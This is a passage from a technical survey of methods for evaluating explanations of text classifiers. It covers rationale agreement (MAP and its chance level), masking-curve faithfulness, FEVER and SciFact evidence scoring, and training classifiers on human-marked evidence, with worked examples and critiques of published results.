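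Two metrics scored close to zero, but these scores exaggerate how badly they did. Both metrics give only a yes-or-no verdict, so the two explanations often get the same one, and a tie counts as a failure. The known reasons were not always reliable. On a task about analogies between capital cities, the edited models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the other one in more than half of the cases, so the edits may not have worked. Sun's thesis includes another framework for checking such metrics, FaithMATE, which covers step-by-step reasoning.

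These metrics don't score highlighted words. For removal tests, Hooker and colleagues ran a simpler check with artificial data. Each example had 16 numbers, only four of which were informative about the label. They deliberately ranked the numbers backwards, with the 12 uninformative ones first, and removed them in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative numbers.

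Hooker and colleagues take this as a success for retraining. But their formula also adds a shared source of noise to all 16 numbers, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to estimate that noise and subtract it. The original model may therefore have relied heavily on those 12. If so, the test without retraining correctly reflected the model's reliance on them, even though the test with retraining correctly identified them as uninformative in the data.

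## Mean average precision as a measure of explanations: a 2020 comparison of attribution methods

DeYoung and colleagues compared attribution methods on a single classifier per dataset, so their results can't show how much the classifier's design affects agreement with people. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) varied the design as well in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, using three kinds of network: a Transformer (BERT), an LSTM and a convolutional neural network (CNN). A CNN scans the text for patterns a few words long and keeps only the strongest match for each. They trained each network from five random starting points and averaged the results.

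The three datasets were e-SNLI, the film reviews with the highlights from 2007, and Tweet Sentiment Extraction, a collection of positive, negative and neutral tweets in which people marked the words that carry the sentiment. Six attribution methods then scored the words. ERASER had already included two of them, LIME and plain gradients. The other four were:

- Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the word's numerical representation.
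- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network.
- Occlusion blanks out one word at a time and records the change in the output.
- Shapley value sampling averages a word's contribution over random combinations of the other words.

Label scores are macro-F1 over classes, and MAP measures agreement with people. The table gives each network's best MAP across all methods.

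| Dataset | Transformer: label F1 | Best MAP | LSTM: label F1 | Best MAP | CNN: label F1 | Best MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.892 | 0.624 | 0.793 | 0.511 | 0.768 | 0.600 |
| Film reviews | 0.856 | 0.193 | 0.567 | 0.110 | 0.773 | 0.125 |
| Tweets | 0.781 | 0.774 | 0.727 | 0.71 | 0.730 | 0.816 |

On e-SNLI, the Transformer leads on both scores. The LSTM labels more pairs correctly than the CNN, but its explanations agree less with human evidence. Both gaps are much larger than the variation between the five training runs.

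Atanasova and colleagues suggest that a model's label score correlates with its agreement with people, and write that the CNN and LSTM always have lower MAP scores than the Transformer. Their figures for the tweets contradict this. The CNN reaches 0.816 with plain gradients, while the Transformer's best result is 0.774, although the Transformer scores five points higher on the labels. With gradient × input, the two networks tie at 0.774.

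### The chance level of MAP

In the table, mean average precision is much higher for tweets than for e-SNLI, and very low for film reviews, mostly because people marked different proportions of the text in each dataset. If they marked half the words, even a random ranking will have many marked words near the top.

As a first approximation, the MAP of a random ranking equals the share of marked words. The exact figure is higher, especially for short texts. For a text of *n* words, *R* of them marked, the expected average precision of a random ordering is:

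(1/*n*) × [*H* + (*n* − *H*) × (*R* − 1)/(*n* − 1)], where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

The ten-word film review has three marked words, and *H* is 2.93, so a random ordering scores 0.45 on average. This is well above the 0.30 share of marked words because a random ordering puts a marked word first in 30% of cases, and precision at that rank is then 1. Of the two rankings compared in the first section, A had an average precision of 0.67 and B had 0.48, which is barely better than chance.

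Atanasova and colleagues also measured the chance level directly by giving words random scores:

| Dataset | Words per text | Marked words | Share marked | Formula, for a text of average length | Measured random MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 27.4 | 5.3 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.297 |
| Film reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.079 |
| Tweets | 20.5 | 10.0 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.573 |

The measured values are slightly higher than the formula gives, probably because texts vary in length and in how much people marked.

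One way to allow for the floor is to divide the gain over chance by the largest possible gain, as Cohen's kappa does for agreement between annotators. For the Transformer, the e-SNLI score of 0.624 becomes (0.624 − 0.297) / (1 − 0.297), or 0.47, and the tweet score of 0.774 also becomes 0.47. The apparent 15-point lead on tweets was entirely due to their denser marking.

The film reviews still score much lower, at 0.12. Some of the gap is due to the highlights from 2007, which are incomplete, rather than to the explanations. BERT also processes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the average review has 835, so the end of many reviews was probably cut off.

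### Why the LSTM agrees less with people

The LSTM has a lower MAP than the CNN on all three datasets, even on tweets, where the two models' label scores are practically equal. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's internal representations may be less in line with human reasoning. It is also possible that the LSTM relies on much the same words as people but attribution methods describe it badly, and MAP can't distinguish between these two explanations.

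The designs of the two networks make the second possibility plausible. Each pattern detector in a CNN passes on only its strongest match, so the gradient goes back only to the few words in that match. An LSTM reads word by word and carries a running summary forward, so every word can influence everything after it, and the gradient spreads more widely. People mark short phrases, which look more like the CNN's matches, but this similarity does not show that the CNN reasons more like a person.

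The study contains a second baseline that makes the LSTM look worse still. Atanasova and colleagues applied the attribution methods to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. These are the MAP scores of plain gradients on e-SNLI:

| Network | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.255 | 0.615 | 0.360 |
| CNN | 0.339 | 0.600 | 0.261 |
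| LSTM | 0.410 | 0.502 | 0.092 |

The untrained LSTM labels pairs no better than a constant guess, with an F1 of 0.176, yet its explanations agree with people considerably better than random scores do. Their lead over random scores is more than half as large as the trained LSTM's. One likely reason is that an untrained LSTM reacts most strongly to words near the ends of the text, and in e-SNLI the second sentence comes last. People always mark words in that sentence when a pair is neutral or contradictory.

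On the film reviews, training barely changed the LSTM's MAP with gradient × input, which was 0.107 before training and 0.110 after. A MAP above the random level therefore doesn't show that an explanation reflects something the model learned, and the untrained network is a more demanding baseline than the random level.

### The masking curve

To measure faithfulness, Atanasova and colleagues masked the highest-scoring 10% of the words in each text, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and calculated the label F1 at each step. They plotted F1 against the share of words masked and took the area under the curve. If an attribution method has found the words the model needs, F1 falls early and the area is small.

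Suppose a classifier has an F1 of 0.90 on intact texts and 0.30 when every word is masked. When words are masked in the order one method ranks them, F1 falls to 0.60 after the first 10% of words and to 0.30 after 20%, then stays there. The area under this F1 curve is 36 on a scale from 0 to 100. With another method's ranking, F1 falls in a straight line from 0.90 to 0.30 and the area is 60, so the first method is more faithful by this measure. The paper's formula uses the fall in F1, which would make larger areas better, but its results table treats smaller areas as better, so the reported figures appear to be areas under the F1 curve itself.

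Unlike ERASER's comprehensiveness, which tracks the model's confidence in whatever label it predicted, the masking curve tracks how often the label is correct. If masking changes a prediction from one wrong label to another, the explanation has found words that mattered to the model, but F1 may hardly change. As in other deletion tests, the masked texts are also unlike anything the networks saw in training, and half of the curve covers texts with more than half their words missing.

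On e-SNLI, random scores gave a MAP of 0.297 and an area of 56.1. The attribution methods scored as follows:

| Method | Transformer: MAP | Area | CNN: MAP | Area | LSTM: MAP | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (length) | 0.615 | 38.0 | 0.600 | 34.2 | 0.502 | 38.3 |
| Gradient × input (length) | 0.624 | 37.1 | 0.580 | 31.6 | 0.511 | 38.0 |
| Gradient × input (mean) | 0.356 | 57.0 | 0.435 | 47.1 | 0.364 | 49.5 |
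| Guided backpropagation (length) | 0.615 | 38.0 | 0.600 | 34.2 | 0.502 | 38.2 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 55.2 | 0.487 | 54.3 | 0.358 | 54.7 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.511 | 56.1 | 0.471 | 51.8 | 0.396 | 51.1 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 48.1 | 0.466 | 56.2 | 0.429 | 51.9 |

"Length" and "mean" are two ways of combining a gradient method's values into a single score for each word. A network represents each word by several hundred numbers, and gradient methods return a value for each of them. "Mean" averages these values, while "length" treats them as a vector and computes its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). For gradient × input on the Transformer, this choice moves MAP from 0.356 to 0.624, a larger difference than any change of network makes.

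Atanasova and colleagues think that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. But smoothing should also have affected plain gradients, which on the Transformer score 0.614 with the mean and 0.615 with the vector length. Cancellation between positive and negative values seems a better explanation. Values of 3 and −3 average to zero, but their vector has a length of 4.2. Cancellation would not affect plain gradients if the software had made their values positive before averaging.

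### Faithfulness and agreement within a model

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that models with high faithfulness don't necessarily have high agreement with people, and vice versa. On e-SNLI, the three gradient methods that use length lead on both measures for every network, but some lower-ranked methods do better on one measure than the other. For the CNN, guided backpropagation with the mean has a MAP of 0.269, below that of random scores, but an area of 47.7. Occlusion agrees with people far better, with a MAP of 0.487, but is less faithful, with an area of 54.3.

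The film reviews are a clearer case. With the Transformer, gradient × input has a MAP of 0.193, nearly two and a half times the random level, but its area is 50.2, compared with 49.3 for random scores. Words that people considered good evidence ranked near the top, yet masking them hurt the classifier no more than masking words at random, possibly because the evidence was redundant. The comparison is rough, since with only 199 test reviews the areas varied by about nine points between training runs.

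Comparisons between networks are less reliable. On e-SNLI, the CNN has smaller areas than the Transformer for most methods, and Atanasova and colleagues suggest that its simple architecture makes it easier to explain. But the CNN's curve also starts lower, at 0.768 instead of 0.892, which reduces the area regardless of the explanation. To adjust for this, each area can be rescaled so that 1 means F1 never fell and 0 means it fell at once to 0.167, the score for giving every pair the same label. With gradient × input, the CNN then scores 0.25, only slightly better than the Transformer's 0.28. With plain gradients, both score 0.29. The LSTM still has the worst score, 0.34 with either method, which fits the suspicion that attribution methods describe it less well.

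The study also gives only one random area for each dataset, although random masking would affect the three networks differently. Without a separate figure for each network, readers cannot tell how much better than chance the methods are on the CNN or the LSTM.

To rank the methods overall, Atanasova and colleagues averaged MAP and the masking area with three other properties: whether the word scores predict the model's confidence, whether explanations are similar when two models process a text similarly, and whether they are similar when one model processes two texts similarly. Because the average includes MAP, it partly reflects agreement with people, so it isn't a ranking by faithfulness. Gradient methods came first or second for every network and dataset. LIME had the highest average for the Transformer on e-SNLI, despite a MAP of 0.465 and a middling area. Gradient methods also need little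 computing. For the Transformer on e-SNLI, Shapley value sampling took about 330 times as much as plain gradients.

### Explaining the correct label or the predicted one

An attribution method explains the model's output for a particular class, so researchers have to choose one. For MAP, Atanasova and colleagues chose the correct label, even for texts that the model got wrong. This suits a comparison with people, who marked evidence for the correct label. It also keeps the set of texts the same for every network and reduces the double counting of label errors as evidence errors. But when the model is wrong, MAP scores an explanation for a class the model didn't predict.

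Suppose a classifier wrongly labels the ten-word review negative. According to occlusion, "enchanting", "romance" and "was" raise the probability of "positive" the most, and "thin" and "plot" lower it. Ranking the words by how much they support "positive", the correct label that the classifier rejected, puts the three marked words first and gives an average precision of 1. With only two classes, a word that raises the probability of one lowers the probability of the other by the same amount, so the ranking for the predicted label is the exact reverse. The marked words are then at ranks 8, 9 and 10, and average precision is 0.22.

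The choice of which label to explain affects some methods more than others. Occlusion, Shapley value sampling and LIME give positive and negative scores, so changing the label can reverse their rankings. Methods that use the length of a gradient ignore sign. In a two-class model, the gradients of the two probabilities are negatives of each other and have the same length, so these methods give the same ranking for both labels. Explaining the correct label therefore can't account for their lead, and probably helped their competitors. But a method that ignores sign can't distinguish words that support a label from words that count against it, and might rank "thin" as highly as "enchanting".

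This matters more when the model is often wrong. The Transformer gets about one e-SNLI pair in nine wrong, so the effect on its MAP should be modest. The LSTM has an F1 of 0.567 on film reviews, so it probably misjudges around four in ten, and for those reviews its MAP is weak evidence of why it chose its label. Reporting MAP separately for correct and incorrect predictions would show the size of the effect.

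### What the same group changed later

In her doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, Atanasova (2022) followed the comparison with work that uses some of its properties as training goals. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) published the group's next large comparison, *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They kept average precision against human marking and a random baseline, but replaced the masking curve with their own versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These check whether the model's own prediction changes when the top words are masked or when only those words remain, so they don't need the correct label. They also added a test of usefulness, which measures whether explanations help a second model predict the first model's output.

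The study compares explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Each pair links the two parts of the input, such as a claim and its evidence. All types of explanation get the same number of words per text, since phrases would otherwise have an advantage in the masking tests. The study tests two pretrained Transformers, BERT and BART, on the SNLI and FEVER datasets.

Almost every result here has to be read against the chance level. With BERT on SNLI, attention scores for single words have an average precision of 0.776, but random words score 0.763, so the gain over the 0.624 from 2020 is less impressive than it looks. Such a high chance level suggests that most of the scored words counted as marked. Across both models and datasets, single-word methods beat random words in only two of 12 cases, by 1.3 and 0.4 points.

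Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein report that pairs of phrases agree better with people than single words do but are less comprehensive, because they include words that don't contribute to the prediction. Part of the better agreement comes from a higher random baseline. With BERT on FEVER, randomly chosen pairs of phrases score 0.675, more than any of the three single-word methods (0.569 to 0.611). Phrases still do better when each type is compared with its own random baseline, as the best phrase method is 4.7 points above chance and the best single-word method is 2.0 points below.

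Sun's thesis defines a word's importance by its contribution to the model's prediction, regardless of the correct label. It also includes a study that uses the model's own behaviour, rather than human marking, as the reference. In that study, a language model receives a text that contradicts something it has memorised. If the model would have answered "Havana" without the text but answers "Accra" with it, the answer must have come from the text, and a good explanation should rank the word "Accra" first. Agreement with this reference is therefore evidence of faithfulness.

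Gradient-based methods, which did best in 2020, were of little use in this test. A new method that reads the signal from a particular attention component inside the model did best in most cases. All the methods became less accurate as the text grew longer, and all were biased by a passage's position in the input. The two studies used different models, tasks and variants of the gradient, so the later result doesn't overturn the earlier one. The new reference also works only when the answer is a word that the model could have taken from the text. The verdict of a film review usually isn't such a word, so for sentiment and similar tasks, researchers still have to rely on human marking and masking tests.

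## Whole sentences as evidence in fact checking and question answering

In fact checking and question answering, the evidence usually consists of whole sentences, whereas highlighting single words works well for film reviews. Readers can judge whether a sentence supports a claim, but a word such as "1997" gives them too little context to do so. Researchers in these fields also often score the label and evidence together, so a system gets no credit for a correct label if its evidence is wrong.

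### The FEVER score

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims, which annotators checked against the introductions of Wikipedia articles and labelled as supported, refuted or "not enough info". For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. About 17% of claims require several sentences. For example, confirming that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous American county requires a sentence placing the riots in Los Angeles County and another, from a different article, about the county's population. ERASER's version of the dataset supplies the relevant article, whereas in the original task the system has to search Wikipedia for it.

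The FEVER score is the share of claims for which the system gives the right label and returns at least one complete set of marked sentences. The system may return up to five sentences, and extra ones do not lower the score. Claims labelled "not enough info" need only the right label.

Thorne and colleagues' own system retrieved five articles per claim, picked five sentences from them and predicted a label. It got 50.9% of the labels right, but its FEVER score was 31.9%. A system that always answered "not enough info" would have scored 33.3%, because a third of the test claims have that label. Evidence precision was 10.8%, but it can't exceed 20% when a claim has one marked sentence and the system returns five.

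The researchers also compared two versions of the system that returned the same sentences but were trained on different examples of "not enough info". Their label accuracy on the development data was similar, at 52.1% and 50.4%, but their FEVER scores were 32.6% and 23.5%. The second version recognised fewer of the "not enough info" claims, the only ones that earn credit without evidence. FEVER scores can therefore differ by nine points even when the evidence is the same.

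### SciFact's joint scores

Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, introduced SciFact, a set of 1,409 scientific claims with 5,183 research abstracts, mostly biomedical. An evidence set here is a minimal group of sentences from which an expert would accept that the abstract supports or refutes the claim. SciFact has four scores, each an F1 over pooled counts:

| Score | What counts as correct |
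|---|---|
| Abstract, label only | An abstract that contains evidence, with the right label |
| Abstract, label and evidence | The same, if the system's sentences (three at most) include a complete evidence set |
| Sentence, selection only | A marked sentence, if the system also found the rest of its set |
| Sentence, selection and label | The same, if the abstract has the right label |

The sentence scores have no limit on the number of sentences, because extra ones lower precision.

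A small example shows how much such scores can differ. Each of four claims has one marked sentence that supports or refutes it. For each claim, system A returns one sentence and system B returns five.

| Claim | A: label | A: marked sentence | B: label | B: marked sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | found | right | found |
| 2 | right | missed | right | found |
| 3 | right | missed | wrong | found |
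| 4 | wrong | found | wrong | found |

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Evidence F1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| FEVER score | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| SciFact, sentence selection and label | 0.25 | 0.17 |

A is better than B at both labels and evidence, but B's FEVER score is twice A's. This is because A's correct labels and correct sentences mostly fall on different claims, and the FEVER score does not penalise B for the 16 irrelevant sentences it returned. SciFact's sentence score does, so A scores higher on it.

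On real data from SciFact, Wadden and colleagues gave their system the abstracts that contain evidence, and it scored 0.747 for labels alone and 0.727 for labels with evidence. This 2-point gap is far smaller than the 19 points on FEVER, partly because SciFact's label score requires the right abstract, while FEVER's label accuracy gives credit even if the system never found the right article. A version trained only on FEVER dropped from 0.663 to 0.518 when evidence was required, so a system can label abstracts fairly well without finding the sentences that experts marked.

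According to *Overview and Insights from the SciVer Shared Task on Scientific Claim Verification* (2021), systems in a competition on SciFact ranked similarly by sentence and abstract scores, but there are exceptions. In *A Paragraph-level Multi-task Learning Model for Scientific Fact-Verification* (2020), a model trained on both tasks at once beat a pipeline on labels (0.798 against 0.766) but was worse at selecting sentences (0.688 against 0.712). On joint scores, the pipeline was ahead by one point at sentence level and behind by one at abstract level. With 300 claims, these gaps may be due to chance. The result of *BEVERS* (2023), a system first built for FEVER, is harder to dismiss as chance. It had the best label score on SciFact's test set, 0.732 against 0.725 for a later system from Wadden's group, but its sentence-and-label score was 0.581 against 0.672.

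### Training with and without marked sentences

In these comparisons the systems differ in many ways. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, kept the model the same and changed only whether it learned from marked evidence. Their model works as follows:

1. It splits the document into sentences and reads each one separately, together with the claim or question.
2. It computes a score for every label from each sentence. The highest of these is its confidence in that sentence.
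3. It outputs the sentence with the highest confidence as evidence, and the label that it predicted from that sentence.

During training, the loss for a document is:

loss = Σ *w*ᵢ × *l*ᵢ

where *l*ᵢ is the label loss when the model reads only sentence *i*, and *w*ᵢ is its confidence in that sentence, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose two sentences have losses of 0.1 and 2.0. With equal weights the total is 1.05, but with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.29. The model thus learns to be confident in sentences that lead to the right label, without knowing which ones people marked. A second version adds a loss that rewards confidence in marked sentences. For some experiments, the model could also choose pairs of sentences.

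Glockner and colleagues used ERASER's versions of the datasets and averaged results over three training runs. Label F1 is macro-F1 over classes. The last column shows the share of texts with both the right label and a complete evidence set.

| Dataset and model | Trained on marked evidence? | Label F1 | Word F1 | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, one sentence | No | 0.901 | 0.737 | 72.2% |
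| | Yes | 0.907 | 0.851 | 83.9% |
| MultiRC, up to two sentences | No | 0.667 | 0.277 | 0.1% |
| | Yes | 0.655 | 0.490 | 7.1% |
| Movies, one sentence | No | 0.533 | 0.078 | 18.4% |
| | Yes | 0.856 | 0.153 | 43.9% |

On FEVER and MultiRC, training on marked evidence greatly improved the extracted evidence but changed the label scores by about a point, less than the variation between runs. This agrees with ERASER's finding for a different design.

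On FEVER there was little room for improvement, since an ordinary BERT that read the full text scored 0.902. Some labels can also be predicted from the claim alone, because certain phrases occur mostly in claims with one label. The model reads the claim alongside every sentence, so it can predict the right label while selecting a sentence that contributed little. Glockner and colleagues also used a test set that other researchers had designed to make such phrases useless. Label F1 fell to 0.651 without marked evidence and 0.678 with it. Better evidence may have helped slightly when the label could not be guessed from the claim, but the scores varied too much between runs to be sure.

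On MultiRC, the model needs support from the passage to accept a proposed answer as true, but it can reject one as false because there is no support. Among the false answers it correctly rejected, the best one-sentence model picked a marked sentence 36.2% of the time without training on marked evidence and 80.3% with it. For true answers it correctly accepted, the figure rose only from 79.4% to 86.5%. Most of the improvement in picking evidence was therefore on answers that the model could already reject without the right sentence. The researchers also deleted all the marked evidence from the passages and tested an ordinary BERT, which still correctly rejected 81.8% of the false answers but correctly accepted only 28.4% of the true ones. In one training run, a one-sentence model reached a label F1 of 0.609 without picking any marked sentences.

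The improved evidence may even be less faithful. When trained without marked evidence, the two-sentence model picked just one sentence in 99% of cases. When trained with it, the model picked two about half the time. Glockner and colleagues looked at cases where the version trained with marked evidence picked the same sentence as the other version and added a second. When it predicted "true", it would have made the same prediction from the shared sentence alone 96.8% of the time, but from the added sentence alone only 51.3% of the time. The model seems to have learned to pick some sentences because people had marked them, even though it didn't need them to predict the label.

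The film reviews are an exception, because their labels did depend on choosing the right sentence. One negative review praises the actors for several sentences before concluding that the film fails. A model that picks a sentence of praise will get the label wrong, and models learned from marked evidence which sentences expressed the overall verdict. Label scores hardly change when many sentences, or none, would lead to the same label.

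### Valid evidence that nobody marked

Redundancy also complicates the scoring of whole sentences. In Glockner and colleagues' example, either of two sentences is enough to support the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One says that she married four times, and the other describes how the first three marriages and the last one ended.

Suppose a system returns only the sentence saying that she married four times. If the reference combines both sentences, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.67. Glockner and colleagues instead compare the output with the single most similar evidence set, which gives an F1 of 1. But a system that returns both sentences then has a precision of 0.50, although both are valid. The FEVER score avoids this problem because it requires only one complete evidence set and does not penalize extra sentences. In SciFact, 45% of the abstracts with evidence have more than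 one evidence set for the same claim. The abstract-level score requires only one of these sets, whereas full recall at sentence level requires all of them.

These rules help only with alternatives that annotators recorded. To find out how many they had missed, Thorne and colleagues gave 1% of the data to expert annotators, who had no suggested time limit and searched all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence. Measured against the experts, the ordinary annotators had a precision of 95.4% and a recall of 72.4%. Many of the sentences they missed were evidence for very general claims. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about films he had appeared in.

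This limits measured precision. A system that returned only valid sentences, and was equally likely to find marked and unmarked ones, would have a measured precision of about 0.72. Recall is affected less because it counts only the marked sentences. The FEVER score gives no credit for a claim if the system found only unmarked evidence.

Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of their system's errors. In 274 of them the label was right but the evidence did not satisfy the scoring rule, and in 210 the system had found evidence that the annotators had missed. If those groups largely overlap, the annotators' incomplete marking of evidence explains much of the gap between the system's label accuracy and its FEVER score; otherwise, the gap is due more to the system retrieving the wrong sentences.

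DeYoung and colleagues treated FEVER's marking of evidence as more or less exhaustive, while Glockner and colleagues say it isn't. The experts' figures don't show whether the marking is more or less exhaustive in ERASER's version, because that version covers one article per claim and some of the evidence the ordinary annotators missed was probably in other articles.

Thorne and colleagues recommended having people check the apparently wrong sentences later. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) did this for a competition and added the valid evidence that participating systems had found to the test set. *SciFact-Open* (2022) builds on a similar idea called pooling, in which annotators judge what several models retrieve. Pooling makes the reference more complete, but it favours the models that contributed to it, because a later system can still lose precision for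 finding valid evidence that those models missed.

### Evidence chosen to convince

Annotators normally mark evidence for the correct answer. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, looked for evidence for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. They used RACE and DREAM, two collections of multiple-choice reading tests for Chinese students of English. They first trained a judge model to answer questions from full passages. For each answer option, an agent then picked the sentence that would make the judge most confident in that option if the judge were given only that sentence instead of the passage. Some agents tested every sentence on the judge, while others learned to predict its output.

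The researchers then took 100 questions from each collection and showed people each question with its options and one sentence. The table gives the results for RACE, which has four options per question.

| Sentence shown | People chose the option it was picked for, if right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Picked by people | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| Picked by the best agent | 74.6% | 31.1% |

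The agent was about as persuasive as people who picked sentences for the same purpose. Using only sentences from the passage, it nearly doubled how often readers chose a given wrong answer. Perez and colleagues point out that agents support right answers more easily than wrong ones, but much of that difference existed before readers saw any sentence. The best agent's sentences added 22 points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones.

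A sentence can be almost perfectly sufficient for an answer even when that answer is wrong. For one DREAM question, three agents each found a sentence that made the judge over 99% confident in a different answer, and at most one of those answers was right.

Some sentences also influenced the judge without convincing people. On RACE, people chose the intended answer 38.4% of the time when shown sentences from an agent that had tried every sentence on the judge, but 42.0% of the time with sentences from the best agent that only predicted the judge's reaction. Perez and colleagues suggest that exhaustive search finds quirks of the judge, which are harder to predict. Evidence picked for one judge also worked on other models, though it worked best on the one it was picked for.

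Showing readers the evidence for all the options together worked better. With about a fifth of the passage, they answered up to 73.2% of RACE questions correctly, compared with 82.3% with the full passage and 52.5% with no passage. Reading only the sentences chosen by the competing agents could also raise the accuracy of a judge trained on short passages, from 44.1% to as much as 50.2% on questions about long ones. Simple agents that matched words or word meanings did as well as the BERT-based agents, or slightly better, on both tests.

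### Recovering hidden citations

Some fact-checking systems write an explanation in their own words and cite numbered evidence passages. In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) test whether the citations are in the right places. They hide every citation of one passage, show annotators the passage and the explanation, and ask which sentences should cite it. They then compute precision, recall and F1 from the overlap between the annotators' choices and the original citations.

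In one example, the claim is that Facebook will donate a dollar each time someone shares a photograph of a sick boy. The hidden citation refers to a passage saying that Facebook makes no such donations. If one sentence of the explanation originally cited this passage, and an annotator picks that sentence and one other, precision is 0.50, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

Three language models explained 100 political claims, using evidence that either people or the model itself had selected. The models date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-4 did best, with an F1 of 0.63 on human-selected evidence and 0.74 on its own selection. For these scores, annotators tested each explanation with one passage hidden. When GPT-4 took the annotators' place and tested every passage, its explanations scored higher with human-selected evidence (0.67) than with its own (0.60).

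Xing and colleagues also measured the share of explanations in which every citation passed, meaning it had an F1 of at least 0.6. With GPT-4 as both writer and annotator, the share was 31% when people selected the evidence and 9% when GPT-4 did. They conclude that human selection leads to better explanations, but GPT-4 selected about five passages per claim and people about three, so explanations based on GPT-4's selections had more citations that could fail. If each passage had the same independent chance of passing in both conditions, the extra passages alone would lower the share from 31% to about 15%. The shares also depend heavily on the annotator, rising to 66% and 35% when GPT-3.5 annotated the same explanations.

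Xing and colleagues call an explanation faithful when it is accurate about its sources, whether or not it reflects the model's reasoning. The model receives the verdict along with the evidence and only has to justify it, so its citations don't show how anyone reached that verdict. The test also doesn't measure factual accuracy, because an annotator could correctly match a sentence to a passage on the same subject even if the sentence misreports the passage.

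## Training models on human-marked evidence: what it costs in accuracy

When a classifier labels texts well but its explanations highlight words that no person would choose, researchers can train it on human-marked evidence to make its explanations more like human ones. Glockner and colleagues did this with whole sentences, and label scores hardly changed on two of their three datasets. Other designs have produced results ranging from a large loss of accuracy to a gain of three points. Much of the difference depends on how researchers use the evidence in training and whether they change the classifier at all.

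### Attention trained on hate speech highlights

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *HateXplain*, introduced a collection of short online posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Several people labelled each post and highlighted the words behind their decision, except in normal posts. The researchers then trained a version of BERT on both the labels and the highlights. As in Kamp and colleagues' experiment, the loss included a penalty for attention that differed from the highlights:

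loss = label loss + λ × attention loss

Attention weights add up to 1, so the highlights must first be converted into shares. With the recommended settings, the target for the ten-word film review would give each of the three marked words about 33% of the attention and each of the other seven about 0.2%. The original version also averaged the annotators' highlights, so a word marked by two of three people would count for two thirds.

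Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, summarise the outcome as better label scores and better comprehensiveness, but worse sufficiency. Accuracy did not fall, but the two tests of faithfulness gave conflicting results on whether the explanations had improved.

### A loss that favours marked words

Resck and colleagues wanted a method that works for any classifier, including those without attention. They train on two losses. The first is the usual label loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For the second, the classifier reads fragments of the text instead of the whole. One fragment contains the marked words, and the others contain words drawn at random from the same text. For one text:

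evidence loss = −ln [ exp(*s*(marked)) / (exp(*s*(marked)) + Σ exp(*s*(random))) ]

Here *s* is the classifier's raw score for the correct label, before conversion to a probability. Suppose "romance was enchanting" gets a score of 2.0 for "positive", and two random fragments, "plot was throughout" and "the but thin", get 0.5 and −1.0. The loss is then 0.24, compared with 1.10 if all three fragments had the same score. Reducing the loss therefore raises the score of the marked words relative to other words from the same text.

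This loss compares fragments but not labels. It would still be 0.24 if all three scores for "positive" fell by five points, even if "negative" then scored higher. A classifier trained on it alone would have little reason to tell good reviews from bad ones, so the researchers combine the two losses:

total loss = *w*₁ × label loss + *w*₂ × evidence loss, where *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1

With *w*₁ at 1, this is ordinary training. Lowering *w*₁ gives the marked evidence more influence.

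Each pair of weights produces a different model, and no pair is best in general. The useful models are the Pareto-optimal ones, meaning that no other model is at least as good on both losses and better on one. Together they form the Pareto frontier. If both losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck), every Pareto-optimal model minimises the total loss for some pair of weights. The non-inferior set estimation (NISE) algorithm uses this fact to choose weights that spread the models along the frontier. Resck and colleagues used it to find 30 models.

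The losses aren't convex when a whole neural network is trained, so they froze the language models and trained only the last layer, which turns the network's representation of a text into a score for each label. Neither loss includes an explanation. They applied LIME or SHAP to each model only after training, then measured how well the word scores matched the human marking.

### What the chosen models gained and lost

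The experiments used HateXplain without its offensive class, the film reviews from 2007, and positive and negative tweets from Tweet Sentiment Extraction. The classifiers were DistilBERT and BERT-Mini, which are small versions of BERT, and a logistic regression on TF-IDF vectors, which count the words in a text and give rare words more weight. From each set of 30 models, the researchers picked one that seemed a good compromise. The table shows how these models differ from models trained in the ordinary way, with LIME as the attribution method and two random fragments per text. Accuracy and AUPRC are in percentage points. Sufficiency has its sign reversed, so an increase is an improvement in every column.

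| Dataset | Classifier | *w*₁ | Accuracy | AUPRC | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | 0.20 | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| | BERT-Mini | 0.29 | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| | TF-IDF | 0.002 | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
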